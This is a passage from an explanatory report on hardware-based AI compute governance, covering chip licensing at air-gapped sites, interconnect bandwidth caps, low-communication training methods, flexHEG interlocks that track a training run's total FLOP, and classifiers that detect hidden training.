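Some of the most sensitive AI work may take place at air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks. O'Gara and colleagues note that many frontier developers want to use air gaps to protect their models, and say that chip licensing should allow this where possible.

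Other industries already license equipment that has no internet connection. Cisco lets customers copy codes by hand between a network device and Cisco's website, but for more than about 30 devices it recommends a license server on the customer's premises. HP's *managing offline licenses* describes such a server for remote-desktop software. The customer activates the licenses on a machine with an internet connection and carries the files to the offline server.

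A data center could store licenses for its chips ahead of time. In the firmware design, a courier would bring in the licenses on a drive. If each license took 200 bytes, licenses for 100,000 chips would fit in 20 megabytes. The courier could bring several months' worth at once, and a chip that restarted could take its next license from local storage.

With random nonces, the courier has to carry the chips' requests out and bring the licenses back, which takes hours or days. After a complete power cut, the chips would be idle until the licenses arrived. If the power failed again before then, the chips would presumably lose their nonces, and the licenses would be useless.

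The outgoing files are also a security problem. Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes of nonces, if it applies to each chip, comes to a gigabyte per renewal for 100,000 chips. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so a guard who inspected the drive couldn't tell whether a spy had replaced some of the nonces with encrypted stolen data. Smuggling out a model with a terabyte of weights this way would take nearly three years of daily renewals, even if the thief used every byte. But a password or a description of a new training method takes up very little space, and a single 16-byte nonce is long enough to hold an encryption key.

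Longer licenses would reduce the traffic, since monthly renewals would send about 12 gigabytes a year out of the site, compared with 365 for daily ones. Nonces made from a block ID and a counter would help more, because the site's guards could work out each one in advance and stop anything that didn't match. However, every block would then need the extra fuses.

### Saved-up licenses

A license that counts work stays valid until the owner loads it, so the owner can save licenses while the issuer is still granting them and use them after it stops. The "seconds of license left" in the formula therefore have to include any licenses the owner has saved but not yet loaded.

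Suppose the owner of the large cluster receives a seven-day license for each chip every week but runs the chips only every other week. After 60 days he has saved about 30 days of running time per chip, enough for another 10^26 FLOP after the issuer refuses new licenses. Saving licenses doesn't increase his total computation, and it leaves expensive chips idle, but it lets him run the chips during an emergency halt, when the issuer wants no computation to happen.

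As a remedy, Petrie proposes in the firmware paper that the issuer require attestation that each chip has used its earlier licenses before granting more. An owner who ran his chips every other week would then receive new licenses half as often. An air-gapped site would have to send these attestations out along with its license requests.

An activation deadline would limit how many unused licenses an owner could hoard, even if he lied about his use. O'Gara and colleagues give this as a main reason for putting a real-time clock on the chip, since a license could then specify the deadline. The clock wouldn't have to be very accurate. If a license is good for seven days of work and the owner must load it within a month, an error of a day or two hardly matters, as long as he can't set the clock back.

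Fresh nonces also make hoarding harder. A license fits only a request that a running chip has already made, so the owner can't collect licenses for chips that are switched off. He might still build up an allowance inside a chip that is on but idle, because a security block's allowance falls only when it permits an operation. But he would have to keep the power on continuously, since a single outage would erase the saved allowance. The issuer could also use its own calendar and refuse to sign more than one week's allowance per chip per week.

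An issuer probably wouldn't want to eliminate reserves of unspent licenses. A busy chip needs its next license at hand, and a remote site may need a few weeks' worth in case the courier is late. But an owner who was refused new licenses could keep running chips on the reserve. With two seven-day licenses in reserve per chip, the large cluster could perform another 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP before it stopped.

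## Can chips limit how many of them work on one job?

An operating license doesn't limit the size of a job, but restrictions built into a chip's own connections might. Chips that train a large model together need fast links, while chips that serve a finished model to users can work with much slower links between groups. Restricting the links might therefore prevent large training runs without affecting most other work. How well this works depends mainly on how slow the restricted links are.

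### Why training needs fast links

Developers usually split a training run in several ways at once. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe what the chips exchange in each:

- In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. After every step, the groups average their gradients, which are the adjustments they have computed for each parameter (each of the model's internal numbers).
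- In pipeline parallelism, each group holds a few consecutive layers of the model and passes its results to the group with the next layers.
- Tensor parallelism divides the multiplications inside a single layer, so chips have to combine partial results at every layer. Developers normally keep it within one machine.
- Expert parallelism suits models made of many specialized parts, or experts, of which only a few process each token (a word or piece of a word). The chips hold different experts and send tokens back and forth among themselves.

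Nvidia's NVLink connections carry hundreds of gigabytes per second between the chips inside a machine, which typically holds eight, while networks between machines carry tens of gigabytes per second. Developers use the fastest links for the exchanges that move the most data and try to run the other exchanges while the chips are computing.

Even data parallelism moves a great deal of data. Take a model with 10^11 parameters and 2 bytes per gradient. The gradients fill 200 GB, and the usual averaging method, a ring all-reduce, sends roughly twice that over each group's link:

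2 × 10^11 parameters × 2 bytes = 400 GB per synchronization.

Sending 400 GB takes 1 second at 400 GB/s and 400 seconds at 1 GB/s. If the arithmetic for one step takes 10 seconds, groups of chips connected by a 1 GB/s link would spend about 98 percent of their time waiting for data.

### Two ways to restrict the links

The RAND report's design uses a fixed set of chips, which could authenticate one another much as a chip verifies a license. Each chip would hold a private key and a manufacturer-signed list of the other members. When a link starts up, the chips at both ends would exchange nonces and sign them. A chip would open the link at full speed only if the signature came from a chip on its list, and would otherwise send data at a low rate.

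A uniform bandwidth cap is simpler than a fixed set. Every link gets the same speed limit, whatever is at the other end, so the chips need no keys or membership lists. But the cap slows small jobs as well as large ones, while a fixed set leaves a job at full speed as long as it fits inside one set.

Either limit has to cover every route out of the chip. An AI chip sends much of its data through its host computer, and it cannot detect whether the host will write that data to a disk or forward it to another set of chips. A fixed-set limit would therefore also have to slow the connection to the host, which lawful users need to load models and data.

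Repairs are difficult because a replacement chip is not on the other chips' lists. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, which used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from faults in chips or memory. At that rate, a set of 144 chips would have one interruption about every 15 days. Only some of these would require a new chip, but the manufacturer would need a quick way to sign a new list when one did. An owner could try to abuse that process to build a larger set.

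Some proposals would reward manufacturers for accepting these limits. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga suggests letting firms in less trusted countries import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year if the chips have approved security features, such as fixed sets or bandwidth limits, and 200 if they do not. He would not extend the offer to China or Russia, because a state might well defeat the features.

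### How large a set, and how slow a link?

A set of chips should be large enough for lawful work but too small to train the models that worry a regulator. The way DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, serves its V3 and R1 models gives an idea of the minimum size. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), it uses 32 linked H800 chips to read users' prompts and 144 to generate the answers. A set of eight chips would rule out this arrangement.

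For the maximum, the useful speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, gives the time that one set working alone would need to reach 10^26 FLOP:

| Chips in the set | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 144 | 55 years |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 289 days |

The range from 144 to 10,000 is wide, so set size by itself is fairly easy to choose. Deciding how much data a set may exchange with the outside is harder.

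*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) compares the bandwidth needed between groups of chips to train and to serve DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. In training, a group would send 1.34 TB of gradients and receive as much at each step, which comes to about 260 GB/s if steps take 10 seconds. A group of 72 chips serving the model might process 10,000 tokens per second per chip, which at 2 bytes per token requires only about 1.4 MB/s to the outside. Training thus needs more than 100,000 times as much bandwidth between groups, and a limit could in principle be set anywhere between the two figures.

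Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose limiting traffic to 1 MB/s, which is slightly too low for their own example of a busy group. They tested the limit on two machines with two A100 chips each. Training a model with 8 billion parameters produced average traffic of 2 to 3 GB/s between the machines, while answering text queries produced about 10 kB/s and generating images produced peaks of 700 kB/s. The difference is large enough that rough measurements could distinguish training from the other two uses. However, they acknowledge that four chips and small models can't show what traffic looks like in a commercial data center, and that the monitoring software ran on machines the owner could alter.

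If the limit is built into each chip, the designer has to allow for the size of the set, because the chips can each send a different part of the gradients at the same time. With a limit of 1 MB/s per chip, a set of 144 could send 144 MB/s. To keep the whole set to 1 MB/s, the designer would have to limit each chip to about 7 kB/s or give the chips some way to share a common allowance.

### What happened when the US limited link speed

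The United States has already used link speed to decide which chips to control. Its October 2022 export rule covered AI chips that exceeded a computing threshold and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China with slower links. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed, with its NVLink speed cut from 900 to 400 GB/s, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek's engineers.

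DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The engineers adapted to the slower links by avoiding tensor parallelism during training. They divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts over groups of 64 chips in eight machines. Each machine had eight network cards, which gave every chip about 50 GB/s of bandwidth to other machines. Avraham and colleagues note that DeepSeek also limited how many machines each token could pass through. With careful scheduling, all of this communication could happen while the chips were computing.

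In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed threshold and based its controls on computing performance alone. Chip makers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing the links, and the A800 and H800 became subject to them.

DeepSeek's success is strong evidence against a limit of hundreds of gigabytes per second, but much weaker evidence against the limits proposed for fixed sets. The H800's links inside each machine still ran at 400 GB/s, which is 400,000 times the 1 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose, and nothing restricted the network between machines. DeepSeek's cluster was also small for a frontier run. At the assumed useful speed, its 2,048 chips would need almost four years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

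### Training with less communication

A more serious problem for bandwidth caps is that developers have learned to train with much less communication. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), from Google DeepMind. Several groups of chips each train their own copy of the model and synchronize only after a set number of steps (*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, 2025). Each group then sends the total change in its parameters since the last synchronization. The method averages these changes to update a shared model, from which every group continues. The original paper, *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), found that training with eight groups performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

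In the earlier example of a model with 10^11 parameters and a 1 GB/s link, one synchronization still takes 400 seconds, but if it happens only every 500 steps, it adds an average of 0.8 seconds per step.

DiLoCo's traffic comes in bursts, which a monitor could detect. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, synchronizing every 500 steps reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s were still clearly distinguishable from the traffic of a model answering queries. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, spreads out the traffic by sending fragments of the model at different times. A limit on total volume would be more useful against this version than an alarm for bursts.

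Much of the recent work comes from groups that train models over the ordinary internet. The largest such run by March 2026, according to its developers, produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that up to 20 participants took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Participants synchronized every 30 steps and sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, with each value reduced to 2 bits. They saved the changes they left out and added them to later rounds. Compression shrank the data by a factor of more than 146, and the chips spent about 94.5 percent of their time computing, compared with 82 percent for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion parameters.

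Lidin and colleagues compare the results with those of earlier models trained over the internet and of two similarly sized models trained in ordinary clusters. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25 percent. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short text.

| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
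|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as the two cluster-trained models, but the models differed in data and training methods, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. So the table doesn't isolate the effect of slow links. It also provides little evidence about the largest runs, because Covenant-72B took only about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is about one two-hundredth of 10^26.

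Google's experiments make a fairer comparison, because they use the same model and data for both methods. For *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The model averaged 70.1 percent on text benchmarks with ordinary training and 69.8 percent with eight loosely connected groups. On image benchmarks, the scores were 58.7 and 58.8 percent. The two methods also scored similarly for models of up to 9 billion parameters. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, or roughly 0.25 to 0.6 GB/s. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

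Google developed this method to keep training running when chips fail, not to get around a bandwidth cap. In ordinary training, one broken chip can stall the whole cluster, whereas loosely connected groups of chips can carry on without it. In simulations of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the new method kept 88 percent of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58 percent for the best ordinary method. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep reducing communication between chips, even if no government limits it.

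### What this leaves of bandwidth caps

The table extends the illustration to the much slower links in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's proposal. It shows the communication time for the model with 10^11 parameters, and each speed is the total for a whole set.

| Speed between sets | Time per step, synchronizing every step | Time per step, synchronizing every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 400 GB/s | 1 second | 0.002 seconds |
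| 1 GB/s | 400 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 1 MB/s | 4.6 days | 800 seconds |

A cap of 1 GB/s would have stopped this run in 2022 but would hardly slow it now. If the arithmetic takes 10 seconds per step, the extra 0.8 seconds adds 8 percent, and the chips could do most of the exchange while computing. At 1 MB/s, the run would be about 80 times slower even with DiLoCo.

The tighter cap would also greatly slow the training of Covenant-72B. With the paper's compression settings, each participant would send about 2 GB per round and download about 37 GB from 19 others. At 1 MB/s, the downloads would take more than ten hours for every 20 minutes of computing. The paper's communication time is hard to reconcile with its link speeds. Lidin and colleagues report limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, and an average communication time of 70 seconds, but sending 2 GB at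 that upload speed takes 143 seconds. Perhaps the limits applied to each chip instead of each group of eight.

Further improvements could use up the tighter cap's roughly hundredfold margin. A developer who synchronized every 500 steps and also compressed the data a hundredfold would cut the 800 seconds to 8. It is unclear whether the two savings can be fully combined. Lidin and colleagues say that synchronizing every 100 steps, as INTELLECT-1 did, reduces quality.

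Small sets are also harder to combine, because they require more copies of the model, and quality tends to fall as the number of copies grows. A cluster of 100,000 chips in sets of 144 would need nearly 700 copies, whereas Google's and Covenant's runs used at most 16 to 20. If the regulator allowed sets of 10,000, the same cluster would need only ten. *SPICE* (2026) reports a method that limits the loss of quality by having each group of chips exchange fewer numbers with more of the other groups, so this obstacle may shrink too.

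A set of chips large enough to serve a model can probably also hold it during training. Standard training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 144 chips with 80 GB each could hold a model of about 700 billion parameters, leaving aside the memory for intermediate results. Developers can also split one copy of a model across groups of chips joined by slow links. Avraham and colleagues did this with Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters that 330 machines, mostly consumer GPUs, trained over the internet in 40 days. They compressed the data passing between pipeline stages about a hundredfold. The run was 63 percent as efficient as training on H100s in one place, and the model came close to the quality of a centrally trained one.

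Some kinds of training hardly need the links. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Most of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which looks like ordinary serving. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that their limit may not stop reinforcement learning or methods that adjust only a small fraction of a model's parameters. A cap also doesn't limit how long a run lasts, so limiting the run's total computation would still require a count across all its chips.

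### What lawful users would lose

A cap strict enough to hinder DiLoCo would also hinder ordinary work, such as loading a model. At 2 bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 is 1.34 TB and would take more than 15 days to load at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending approved models through a server that the inspector trusts. Because loading a model only requires data to move onto the chip, a chip could perhaps allow fast input and restrict only output. But training groups also receive updates, so an owner might use the fast input to distribute them.

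Serving a large model can also take more than one group of chips. DeepSeek uses 32 chips to read prompts and 144 to write answers. The first group has to send the second its intermediate results, which are much larger than the text itself. Either all 176 chips would have to belong to one set, or the cap would need an exception for this traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test a system split this way. Their image generator came within 30 percent of the limit while handling only one request every two seconds, so a busy image service would probably need a higher limit.

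The limit would also affect universities and smaller companies. A laboratory with 500 chips in sets of 144 could not efficiently train one model on all of them, even though all 500 would need almost 16 years to reach 10^26 FLOP at the assumed useful speed. Weather models and other scientific simulations can also run across many chips that constantly exchange data. Larger sets would affect these users less, but a developer trying to combine sets would need fewer copies of the model.

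## Can chips measure and cap a whole training run?

A per-run cap applies to a model, but a chip can count only its own operations. Take a cluster of 5,000 chips and a cap of 10^25 FLOP. At the useful speed assumed earlier, the cluster performs

5,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second,

so it reaches the cap in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

Adding up the counts of all 5,000 chips wouldn't reliably give the size of the run. Some chips may have worked on other models in between. Developers also save copies of a half-trained model, called checkpoints, and can resume training from one on different chips, whose counters don't include the earlier work. They can even sell a checkpoint to another company. To enforce the cap, a running total has to be kept with the model whenever it moves to other chips.

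### A second processor beside each AI chip

FlexHEG is the most detailed design for using chips to measure and cap a whole training run. David Dalrymple's original idea was a chip that would enforce an internationally agreed set of rules by itself and report nothing. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that this is probably not feasible at first, partly because some rules depend on facts a chip can't detect, such as what a user intends to do with a result. Their broader version can enforce rules on the chip and also lets owners prove claims about their work to outsiders.

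Each AI chip, or a small group of them, shares a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer that runs the checks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends placing this processor on the path that all data and instructions take into and out of the AI chip, an arrangement called an interlock. There, the guarantee processor can read or block whatever passes, without relying on the AI chip to report where its data came from. It can also treat the AI chip as a black box, which should make it easier to fit the same device to chips from different makers.

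The interlock encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. Before a job starts, the operator declares which devices will send data to which. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices on its list, either in a stored table or by asking an outside authority, which could refuse to provide them. It then generates a random session key, sends each approved device an encrypted copy, and uses the key to encrypt all its outgoing data. This gives the guarantee processors a reliable record of which chips can contribute to a job, and they could use the same method to restrict the job to a fixed set of chips.

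Each sender in this protocol uses one session key for all its recipients, so an attacker who breaks into a single device can read the traffic of every device that sends to it and can imitate those senders. Petrie and Aarne suggest a partial remedy, in which each sender occasionally signs with its private key. They estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would use about 3 percent of the chip's computing power, or 11 percent if the interlock encrypted everything that passes between the chip and its memory.

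The rules are software on the guarantee processor, so whoever controls updates could lower a cap or change the counting method on chips already in use. An owner might refuse to install an unwelcome update. To prevent that, each operating license could require a minimum version of the rules, though an owner with a three-month license could still delay a new rule for up to three months.

### From software to new chips

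Petrie and Aarne compare four places to run the checks, from ordinary software to circuits in a new chip.

| Where the checks run | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the host computer | Quickest to deploy; outsiders can write it | Can prove what ran, but the owner can run other software instead |
| Firmware on existing parts | Works on hardware already sold; may have direct access to the chip's state | Needs the manufacturer's help and relies on the security the hardware already has |
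| An added or replaced part | Fits existing machines and several makes of chip | Easier for an owner to detach |
| Circuits in a new chip or board | Best access to data; hardest to remove | Takes years and can't help with chips already sold |

For a project without a chip maker's help, they favor the network card, which connects a machine to the rest of the data center. All traffic between machines already passes through it, many cards already encrypt data, and some operators install their own. But chips in the same machine or rack exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network card. Nvidia's NVL72 rack links 72 chips this way. Interlocks on the network cards could treat each rack as a single large chip, which might be enough to count a run's total computation if they could measure all the work done inside the rack.

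Much of this is still a research plan. The only flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power use. They estimate that an outside team would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a working version.

### How the count follows a model

Petrie and Aarne's method for counting across chips assumes that each interlock can count its own chip's operations. The interlock might use the chip's performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip, or an estimate from power use. Any error in these counts also appears in the total. If every count were 10 percent too low, the example cluster would run for 64 days and perform 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP before it stopped.

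Given a good local count, the method works as follows:

1. The operator switches every chip off and on again, which clears its memory.
2. Each interlock creates a new session ID and sets that session's count to zero.
3. The count rises as the chip works. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock puts its whole log in front of the data. The log lists every session that could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
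4. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
5. The sum of the log is the run's total so far. If an operation would take the total past the cap, the interlock blocks it.

Keeping a separate count for each session prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each message carried only a running total, chip A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. With separate counts, chip A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for chip B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

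Each log entry takes about 28 bytes, so the log for 5,000 chips is about 140 kilobytes. For a million chips it would be roughly 30 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne consider insignificant beside the gigabytes that chips usually exchange. The load would be heavier for small, frequent exchanges, and they suggest that some devices could summarize the counts of whole groups.

A chip may also keep computing while it sends a long message, so the end of the message could contain work missing from the log at the front. The interlock therefore adds a margin to its count in advance and halts the transmission if the chip exceeds that margin. The margins don't build up as data passes from chip to chip, because each interlock keeps the highest count for a session instead of adding counts together.

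Suppose the developer stops the example run on day 30, when the total is 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and saves a checkpoint. The system attaches a signed certificate that contains the full log. A month later, another company buys the checkpoint and loads it onto its own 5,000 chips. The chips' interlocks start new sessions at zero, read the certificate and add its 5,000 entries to their logs. The new owner can train for about 28 more days before the interlocks stop the run.

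None of this requires the company to show its log to a regulator. Petrie and colleagues describe the records as receipts. The guarantee processors can combine these into one signed statement, for example that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. A company could also use receipts to show that it had no secret run in a given month. If the receipts for its known jobs account for everything its chips could have computed that month, there was no capacity left for another run.

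### Data that arrives without a count

The company that bought the checkpoint could try to discard the certificate and load the weights as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". In their design, the interlock would let in only small amounts of unexplained data and log how much had entered, so that small amounts couldn't add up to a large one. Anything larger would need either an auditor's approval or a long wait.

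An auditor would inspect samples of the data, check their sources and sign a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The interlock would then accept only data that matched the hash. The auditor would have to look at the contents, because the amount of data alone wouldn't reveal a hidden checkpoint. At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with 10^11 parameters takes up 200 GB, while a trillion tokens of training text take up several terabytes.

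The other option is to accept only data that has existed for some time. The developer could prove the data's age by publishing its hash in a public blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to backdate. In Petrie and Aarne's example, with a 10^26 cap and a three-month delay, a developer who kept restarting from old checkpoints would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

A delay slows each model, but the owner can keep the example cluster busy by training other models in the meantime. With three models in rotation, each would train for 58 days and then wait 116 days while the chips worked on the other two. After ten turns each, all three would have reached 10^26 FLOP, ten times the cap. The main drawback for the owner is that the first model would be ready after 4.4 years instead of 1.6. A firm cap would therefore need auditors, and delays could at most supplement them.

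Petrie and Aarne also suggest that a delay of a few seconds could stop an owner from secretly combining several clusters. That holds for ordinary training, in which chips exchange results at every step, but not for DiLoCo. If each step takes 10 seconds and the clusters synchronize every 500 steps, they exchange data once every 83 minutes, and a few extra seconds would hardly matter. The delay would have to last hours, or the interlock would have to limit how much unexplained data could come in.

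### Telling training from ordinary use

Counting operations doesn't distinguish training a model from using it. If interlocks blocked all work above the cap, a model trained up to the full 10^25 FLOP could never be used. The rule has to allow the model to serve users but not to train further, so the guarantee processor needs a way to distinguish the two. Petrie and Aarne discuss four ways to do this.

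A later audit reveals more than the other approaches. The idea goes back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for verifying rules on large training runs. O'Gara and colleagues describe his "training transcripts" as saved snapshots of a model's weights. In the flexHEG version, the hardware takes snapshots of the chip's memory at random times and securely stores their hashes. At the audit, the developer hands over the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how the chip got from each one to the next. A false explanation would be hard to construct, but the developer has to share trade secrets and skilled engineers have to study them. Because the audit happens after the run, it can expose a breach of the cap but can't prevent it.

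Scanning requires the least work from developers, who can leave their code as it is. The guarantee processor checks power use, memory use and traffic between chips for signs of training. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the number of chips, steady use near peak speed and particular communication patterns could identify frontier training. But an owner can keep changing a program until it passes. Keeping the test secret and running improved tests on old records would help, but only against owners who are afraid of being caught.

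A declared compute graph would be harder to fake. The developer's software would list every mathematical operation and data transfer, either in advance or as they happen, and the guarantee processor would recompute random pieces to check the list. Ideally, that processor would be as powerful as one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. The list would grow by an estimated 10 kilobytes per second per chip, or about 250 terabytes for the example run, so the guarantee processors would have to summarize it as they went. Petrie and Aarne see this as the most valuable target for ambitious research. They estimate that the description language and the checks would take about 20 person-years, plus 4 for tools to translate existing programs.

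Developers could instead be required to write their programs in an approved software framework, perhaps a modified version of PyTorch, which many already use. The framework could require developers to enter a model's size before training starts, or omit functions that a forbidden job would need. This would make checking simple, but developers would have to fit their work to the framework, and a bug in such a large library could let them bypass its restrictions.

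### How well scanning works in tests

Scanning is the approach with the most test results so far. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once per second. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine GPU models and trained a classifier to identify which jobs were training. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, but wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the samples that weren't training. In a cluster of 5,000 chips serving users, that could mean around 150 false alarms at any moment. A regulator would have to combine readings from many chips, or over a longer time, before acting.

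Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to beat their own classifier with 20 types of disguise. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings and, for example, run a copy of it and pause training whenever the copy began to flag it. The best of these tricks escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining on examples, the classifier caught every disguise included in those examples, but only 43 to 87 percent of the training hidden by a last-round disguise that was left out. Disguised training spread over several GPUs was much easier to catch, with at least 99.6 percent detected. That is encouraging for a cap on large runs, although the biggest test used only eight GPUs.

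These results depend on untampered readings, but the owner controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume protected hardware such as flexHEG. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were new to the classifier.

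Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises. For three of them, the classifier's detection rate stayed at or above 99 percent even when it had not been trained on the disguise being tested. The fourth used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model, and hid the short updates among long stretches of serving. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the AI model, but rose to at least 98 percent when they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. With the largest slowdown, the example cluster would need more than six months to reach 10^25 FLOP. LoRA is mainly a way to adapt an existing model, so the LoRA disguise is a greater threat to rules on fine-tuning than to a cap on large new runs.

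A classifier trained on known tricks may miss new ones. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead recorded the current only during the work the owner had declared, serving and idling, and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, this caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained training, disguised or not. When training alternated with serving, the monitor caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if one per 8.8 hours were typical, 5,000 chips would produce about 570 false alarms an hour.

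Kimpson's method relies on recordings that contain only permitted work. When he added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all the training in one test that ran training alongside serving. It still caught more than 99 percent of openly run training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training job wouldn't have noticed the problem. The test model also had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson didn't test the monitor against an owner who adjusted a disguise to fool it.

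### What counts as one run?

Even perfect measurements wouldn't determine which computation belongs to a run. The log includes all the computation that could have influenced a model. This rule is clear, but it may not be what lawmakers intend. The log also misses influence that passes through people. A developer might use 5 × 10^24 FLOP on trial runs and then type the best settings into a new job by hand. The settings are only a few bytes, so the interlocks would let them in and start the new count from zero.

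Developers can merge two models by averaging their weights, and the logs let the interlocks add up the training compute without double-counting. If each model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and they shared no training, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the interlocks would block the merger. If both started from the same checkpoint, which had taken 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the sessions that produced it would appear in both logs. The interlocks would count those sessions once, so the total would be only 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

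Chips can easily measure the compute used in fine-tuning, but it is hard to define how that compute should count toward a cap. Suppose a hospital buys a model that took 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and wants to use another 2 × 10^23 FLOP to adapt it to medical records. The interlocks would stop the job because the total would be just over the cap. A law could exempt small amounts of fine-tuning, but an owner could then exceed the cap by running many exempt jobs in a row, unless the certificate also recorded how much of the exemption was left.

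If the owner may copy the weights to chips without guarantee processors, any computation on those chips goes uncounted. Petrie and colleagues think further work on such chips is unlikely to add more capability than a tenfold increase in computation would. They suggest a cautious limit on which models may leave the system.

In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate a model's attempts at a task appear to be only serving the model, but they send their logs with their results, so their work is counted in the total. Petrie and Aarne note that work on messages a chip never sends may not be counted. For example, if a chip produced only failed attempts and sent none of them, its work would be missing from the total. The developer could fix this by having every chip send its log regularly, but a dishonest developer would have no reason to do so, so the rule would have to require it.

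Lawmakers face a harder problem because ordinary use can turn into training. A company might update its model every night using that day's conversations with users. By the log's standard, the computation behind all those conversations would count toward the model. A law that exempted it would give developers a reason to label reinforcement learning as customer service. Rahman and Tajdari tested classifiers on this kind of continuous learning and on training mixed with serving. Their original classifier detected only 52 to 60 percent of these workloads. After they trained it on other disguises, it detected 87 to 100 percent.

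A company could avoid the count altogether by training ten specialist models to 10^25 FLOP each and writing a program that sends every question to the right one. No weights or gradients pass between the models, so the chips have no straightforward way to detect that they form one system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model. They suggest having developers report their runs, so that a regulator could notice ten similar ones. They also raise the idea of checking that a human user wrote each input, but that would interfere with the many ordinary programs that call a model automatically.

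Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The log can miss this if the outputs leave the system. While they stay within it, they carry the old model's log, and the new model inherits the old model's whole count. This happens even if the new model is trained on only one sentence of output, because the log records that the old model could have influenced the new one, but not by how much. A law could set a minimum share of the training data below which the old count didn't apply.

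Once the outputs leave the system as plain text, the log no longer goes with them. Anyone can collect the text and load it as new data, and it is just as useful three months later. An auditor would have to work out whether a person or a model wrote it, and the best method Petrie and Aarne propose is to check the sources of random samples. That check could easily fail for text gathered from the public web, where people post model outputs without saying so.

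## How well could the lock withstand its owner?

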